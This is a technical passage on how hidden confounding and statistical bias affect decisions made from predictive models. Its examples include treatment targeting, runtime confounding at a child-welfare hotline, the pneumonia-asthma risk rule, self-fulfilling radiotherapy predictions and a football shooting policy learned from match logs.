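The estimation error measures the distance from a reference analysis, not from a known causal effect. If a published study had hidden confounding, a system that reproduced its estimate exactly would score perfectly and have the same bias. The benchmark also accepts only one specification for each question, although Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that several may be defensible. It therefore tests whether a system can reproduce expert practice. Comparisons with experiments would be needed to find out how close the estimates are to the truth.

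## When does the difference change a decision?

A biased estimate leads to a wrong choice only if it and the true effect fall on opposite sides of the threshold for acting. In Model A, raising the treatment by one unit raises the outcome by 1, but regression gives an estimate of 2. Suppose each unit of treatment costs 0.8, in the same units as the outcome. The true effect and the estimate both exceed the cost, so relying on the estimate leads to the right choice, which is to treat, although the gain per unit is 0.2 instead of the expected 1.2. If the cost is 1.5, the estimate still favours treatment, but each unit produces a net loss of 0.5.

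Only costs between 1 and 2 lead to a mistake here. An error of the same size from a badly fitted model would lead to the same mistake, but the analyst should correct it differently.

### Choosing treatments without accurate effects

Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, argue that choosing treatments and estimating effects are different tasks. For example, a firm may want to send an offer to customers whose chance of buying would rise by at least one percentage point as a result. The firm needs to know which customers meet that threshold, and overestimating the effect for a customer who meets it does no harm. A suitable measure of success is regret, the average outcome under the best choices minus the average outcome under the choices made.

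Confounded data can even produce better choices than an experiment, because they are often more plentiful. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2025), in *Observational vs. Experimental Data When Making Automated Decisions Using Machine Learning*, compare a precise but confounded estimate with an unbiased but noisier one. Let b be the true effect minus the average confounded estimate, and let m be the true effect minus the threshold. If both estimates are normally distributed and confounding is the only bias, the confounded estimate leads to fewer mistakes when

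b/m < 1 − (standard error of confounded estimate / standard error of experimental estimate)

The ratio b/m is the "boundary bias". It is negative if confounding pushes the estimate further onto the correct side of the threshold, and greater than one if confounding pushes it onto the wrong side. In the table, the true effect is 1, and the standard errors are 0.05 for the confounded estimate and 0.4 for the experimental one.

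| Cost | Average confounded estimate | Boundary bias | Wrong choices, confounded data | Wrong choices, experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | −5 | almost 0% | 31% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2% | 31% |
| 1.5 | 2 | 2 | almost 100% | 11% |

More confounded data would help in the middle row, where the average estimate is biased but still above the cost. In the bottom row, it would only make the wrong choice more likely.

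To see how often confounded data are good enough, Fernández-Loría and Provost used 7,700 partly simulated datasets from a causal inference competition. They added hidden confounding by shifting the outcomes of all treated people, then trained one model on the confounded data and another on a simulated experiment. With 4,000 training cases each, the confounded model chose treatments at least as well in the following shares of datasets:

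| Confounding, as a share of the average effect | Confounded model at least as good |
|---|---|
| −100% | 1% |
| −50% | 11% |
| 0% | 47% |
| +50% | 22% |
| +100% | 20% |

When the samples were equally large, the experiment usually did better than the confounded model. The model compared more favorably with smaller experiments. Experiments also assign treatments at random to people who might have benefited from a considered choice. With confounding of 50% in either direction, a 4,000-person experiment typically made up for this loss only if more than about 120,000 people were still waiting for a decision. This figure excludes datasets in which one option was better regardless of the number of people.

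The confounding in the simulation shifted every estimated effect by the same amount, so it could not change which people appeared to benefit most. This favoured the confounded data, because real confounding can vary between people.

### The conditions concern the confounding itself

An analyst needs the true effect and the size of the confounding bias to calculate the boundary bias, but confounded data provide neither. Models A and B generate identical data, but the true effect is 1 in Model A and 2 in Model B. If the treatment costs 1.5, the right choice is to withhold it in Model A and give it in Model B, so no rule that uses only the data can be right in both.

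Fernández-Loría and Provost also derive conditions under which confounded estimates still rank people correctly by effect, which is enough if, for example, a budget covers only the top 10%. In their model, people receive the treatment when a partly hidden inclination towards it is above zero. Both the effect and the outcome without treatment depend linearly on this inclination, and the recorded characteristics must not push the effect in the opposite direction.

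Suppose that people who are more inclined to take a treatment benefit more from it and would also do better than others if untreated. The estimates then still rank people correctly by the size of their effect if everyone has more than a 50% chance of treatment. If inclination is normally distributed, the hidden gap between treated and untreated people is 1.60 standard deviations when the chance of treatment is 50%, 1.81 when it is 84% and 2.43 when it is 98%. The people with the largest effects therefore get the largest overestimates. Below 50%, the overestimates shrink as the chance of treatment rises, and the order can reverse.

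Fernández-Loría and Provost call such conditions "inherently nontestable". They suggest rough checks, such as testing whether the recorded characteristics that predict treatment also predict larger effects. These checks can show that a dataset is unsuitable, but they assume that the hidden confounding resembles the recorded kind.

A small experiment is a much better check. Fernández-Loría and Provost used data from a randomised online advertising trial by the company Criteo, with nearly 14 million users. They created confounding by removing the treated users least likely to visit the advertiser's website and the untreated users most likely to visit it. They judged this likelihood by one strong predictor, which they then hid. This raised the raw estimate of the advertisement's effect on visits from 1.03 to 4.08 percentage points.

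A model trained on a 50,000-user experiment estimated the advertisement's average effect more accurately than one trained on the confounded data. But when the researchers used the experiment to compare the models' targeting choices, the model trained on confounded data generally did better, except when only a small share of users would see the advertisement. Testing a targeting rule takes far fewer cases than learning one, so a firm can train on its ordinary records and check the result with a modest experiment.

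### Matching the remedy to the bias

If the bias does change the decision, the right remedy depends on its source. The table uses earlier examples where possible.

| Source of error | More data of the same kind | Larger model | More covariates | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden confounder (Model A) | No help | No help | Helps if they record the confounder | Helps |
| Recorded confounder, badly modelled (body weight) | No help | Helps | No help | Helps, but unnecessary |
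| Weak confounder dropped by regularisation | Helps | No help | No help | Helps if large enough |
| Some people never received the treatment | No help | No help | No help | Helps |

An experiment is often the most expensive option and is sometimes unethical, even though it appears to help in every case. It can also be unnecessary, as in the body-weight example, where the records already contain the answer. A small experiment can replace a modest bias with a large random error.

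### Confounders that are missing at the time of use

Sometimes the training data include every confounder but the finished model can't use them all. Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova named this problem "runtime confounding" in *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding* (2021). Their main example is a child-welfare hotline, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. What the caller says affects that decision and is also related to what happens to the child. The agency records the call, but its software can't analyse speech quickly enough to include it in a risk score. Race may also have influenced past decisions, but the agency might not be allowed to use it as an input.

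The usual approach discards the unavailable variables and trains on cases that received the treatment. Let V be the variables available at the time of use and Z the unavailable confounders. The resulting bias in the predicted outcome under treatment x is

b(v) = Σ_z E[Y | X = x, V = v, Z = z] × [P(Z = z | V = v, X = x) − P(Z = z | V = v)]

The bias here is the prediction minus the truth, which has the opposite sign from Akbar and colleagues' definition. In the invented population of workers, suppose ability is in the training data but unknown for new applicants. The bias in predicted pay with a degree is $40 × (0.8 − 0.5) + $30 × (0.2 − 0.5) = $3, which is the difference between the graduates' average of $38 and the correct $35. Guessing an applicant's ability from V doesn't help, because the guess contains no information beyond V.

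Coston and colleagues' remedy has two stages:

1. Among cases that received the treatment, train a model to predict the outcome from both V and Z.
2. Use that model to predict the outcome under treatment for every case, including untreated ones. Then train a second model to reproduce those predictions from V alone.

The first stage predicts $40 for high-ability workers and $30 for low-ability workers. Averaging these predictions over all 1,000 workers gives $35, and the final model no longer needs ability as an input. A doubly robust version also corrects these predictions with a model of the probability of treatment.

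Coston and colleagues simulated 3,000 cases with 500 variables, of which 400 were available at the time of use. They also tested a final model that had to be linear when the true relationship was curved. The table gives the mean squared error.

| Method | Final model correctly specified | Final model too simple |
|---|---|---|
| Usual approach | 16.6 | 35.5 |
| Two-stage | 12.3 | 32.1 |
| Two-stage, doubly robust | 11.1 | 31.3 |

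In one version of the simulation, the doubly robust method reduced the error by about 4 to 6 points, but the overly simple final model added about 19 or 20 points regardless of method, so statistical bias was the larger problem. In another version, random forests had so much estimation error that the usual approach did best when confounding was weak.

One test used more than 30,000 real hotline calls from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to predict which families would be offered services if the agency investigated. The estimated error fell from 0.290 with the usual approach to 0.249 and 0.248 with the two-stage methods. These figures depend on the assumption that race, the allegations and the administrative records include every confounder, because the evaluation relies on it just as the methods do.

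Analysts can also create hidden confounding themselves. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) warns that reducing health records to a simplified patient state, a common practice when learning treatment policies, can turn recorded information into hidden confounders. Collecting data on more patients would not fix this, but going back to the full records might.

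### A risk model that learned from past care

In the 1990s, an American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) reports that one system learned a rule linking asthma to a lower risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

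Suppose 25% of asthmatic patients would die if treated at home and 8% if treated in intensive care, and 95% received intensive care. Their observed death rate would be 0.95 × 8% + 0.05 × 25% = 8.85%. If other patients had a death rate of 11%, an accurate model would rank asthmatic patients as safer and might recommend sending them home, where their risk is 25%.

The model reproduces the observed risk correctly, so this error is not statistical bias, but the observed risk doesn't answer the hospital's question. In *Prediction meets causal inference*, van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020) distinguish the risk under customary care from the risk if the patient never received the treatment. If the treatment works, the risk under customary care is lower, and a doctor who mistakes it for the untreated risk may treat too few people. Their example is QRISK3, a tool that predicts heart attacks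 and strokes. Its developers studied people who weren't taking statins at the start but ignored any statins those people took later.

Data from more patients would only make the 8.85% estimate more precise. A larger model would not help either. On one dataset, the project's neural networks had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome above one who didn't.) The researchers assumed the networks had also learned the asthma pattern and decided the networks were too risky to use. Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on data from 9,847 patients. It was more accurate than logistic regression, and it learned the same pattern.

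Better covariates could help, but the records would have to include the care each patient received and the reasons for it. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, doctors suspected that asthmatic patients also notice breathing problems earlier and seek help sooner, which data on intensive care alone would not show. Once the model includes treatment, ordinary confounding also becomes a concern, because doctors give more care to sicker patients. If almost no asthmatic patients stayed at home, even perfect records would provide little information about their risk there.

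An experiment that randomly sent asthmatic patients home would answer the question but would be unethical. Caruana and colleagues instead propose editing the model by hand. Setting the asthma coefficient to zero would stop the model from treating asthma as protective, but it would still understate the risk if asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so an expert might choose a positive value.

For treatments that already have trials, Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (*Treatment Drop-in*, 2021) support using the trial's estimated effect to adjust the risk model. The adjustment may not always change much. In *Making predictions under interventions*, a New Zealand study of cardiovascular risk, a non-causal model's results were often similar to those of causal approaches.

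Monitoring a model's accuracy after a hospital adopts it can also fail to reveal harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that reserves radiotherapy for cancer patients with the best predicted survival. Suppose equal numbers of patients have slow-growing and fast-growing tumours, and the hospital used to treat everyone.

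| | Six-month survival with radiotherapy | Six-month survival without |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour | 70% | 70% |
| Fast-growing tumour | 40% | 20% |

The model correctly predicts better survival for slow-growing tumours, so the hospital stops treating the fast-growing ones, which are the only ones that respond to treatment. Survival among patients with fast-growing tumours falls from 40% to 20%. This widens the survival gap between the two groups, which raises the model's AUC from about 0.65 to 0.75. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would think the model had improved.

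### A policy learned from logged actions

Footballers often choose not to shoot, even near the goal. In *Should They Shoot?*, Verronneau, Ortiz-Angel and Perchet (2026) tried to learn from match records when shooting is the better choice. Players shot in 31.4% of the 22,507 decisions in the test data. Of the versions compared, one neural network had the highest AUC for predicting goals (0.804), but its estimated effects implied that players should shoot 81.8% of the time.

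The likely cause is hidden confounding that is strongest where players rarely shoot. Suppose that from a certain position, a shot scores 20% of the time if the goalkeeper is badly placed and 1% otherwise. The goalkeeper is badly placed in 5% of cases, and players shoot only then. Keeping the ball leads to a goal 4% of the time in either case. In the recorded data, shooting appears to add 16 percentage points to the chance of a goal, but shooting every time would score only about 2% of the time, 2 points less than keeping the ball. A model without data on the goalkeeper's position would recommend always shooting.

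More matches would add more of the same carefully chosen shots, and a larger network would fit their success rate more closely. More data could reduce the statistical error in situations where shots are rare, but the estimate would still converge to the wrong value. Better covariates, such as what the player could see, would address the confounding. Having players shoot at random in league matches would too, but no team would agree to it.

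Verronneau and colleagues instead add a penalty when the estimated best action differs from what the player did. In a simulation with a known true effect, the unpenalised network recommended shooting in 99% of situations. A moderate penalty reduced this to about 30% and cut regret from 0.46 to 0.13 percentage points. In the situations where shots were rarest, 63% of the estimated effects still had the wrong sign with the penalty, down from 87% without it.

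In the simulation, the confounder had the form that the penalty is designed to correct. On the real matches, the paper judges policies partly by how closely they agree with the players, which the penalty directly encourages. Professional players are probably right more often than a policy of nearly always shooting, but agreement with them can't show that a team would score more goals by following the policy.

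Testing a new policy on the old records has the same weakness. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment by Oberst and Sontag with a simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They hid each patient's glucose level and diabetes status, then learned a treatment policy from the remaining data. Evaluations based on the records overestimated the policy's value, and the policy performed poorly in the simulator.

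A more cautious approach is to avoid actions whose value depends on unknown confounding. In *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023) train several models that fit the same records but use different assumptions about the hidden variable. They lower an action's estimated value where the models' estimates differ. These differences can remain even with unlimited data, unlike ordinary uncertainty about a model's parameters. A few models can't represent every possible confounder, so an action may still be unsafe when their estimates agree. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) instead chooses the policy with the best worst-case result, given an assumed limit on how strongly hidden confounders affect treatment.

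### Acting far from past practice

The two biases can change in different ways when a system chooses treatments that were rare in the past. In the earlier example of a straight line fitted to a curve, the causal function was x + 0.5x², the line was 1 + 2x and the hidden confounder C was normally distributed. Suppose instead that C is either −1 or 1, with equal probability, and the equations stay the same. The best-fitting line is the same, but the confounding bias becomes −2 tanh(x), which levels off at −2 as x increases.

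| x | Confounding bias, normal C | Statistical bias, normal C | Confounding bias, two-valued C | Statistical bias, two-valued C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | 1 | −1.93 | 0.93 |
| 4 | −4 | 7 | −2.00 | 5.00 |
| 6 | −6 | 17 | −2.00 | 13.00 |

The statistical bias grows quickly in both versions because a straight line moves further from a curve. The confounding bias grows in only one version, because it depends on what kinds of cases received treatment x in the past rather than on how unusual x is. If a hospital had assigned its highest dose by lottery, for instance, there would be no confounding at that dose, even if few patients received it.

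A more flexible model could remove the statistical bias where there are enough cases, but in the version with normal C, only about one case in 90,000 has x above 6. Where there are no cases, the regression function is undefined, so the prediction depends entirely on how the model extrapolates. Extrapolation can also carry confounding bias into the new region. In Model A, a line fitted to ordinary cases overestimates the effect of every additional unit, however far the line extends.

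Once the system starts choosing treatments, its records will have different confounding from the old ones. If its choices depend only on recorded information, and nobody overrides them for unrecorded reasons, the new records have no hidden confounding of the treatment. Facebook's advertising data lacked this advantage because the company did not usually keep all the information its auctions used. A system that always makes the same choice for the same kind of case also leaves no overlap between treatment groups. Recording every input and occasionally choosing at random would address both problems.
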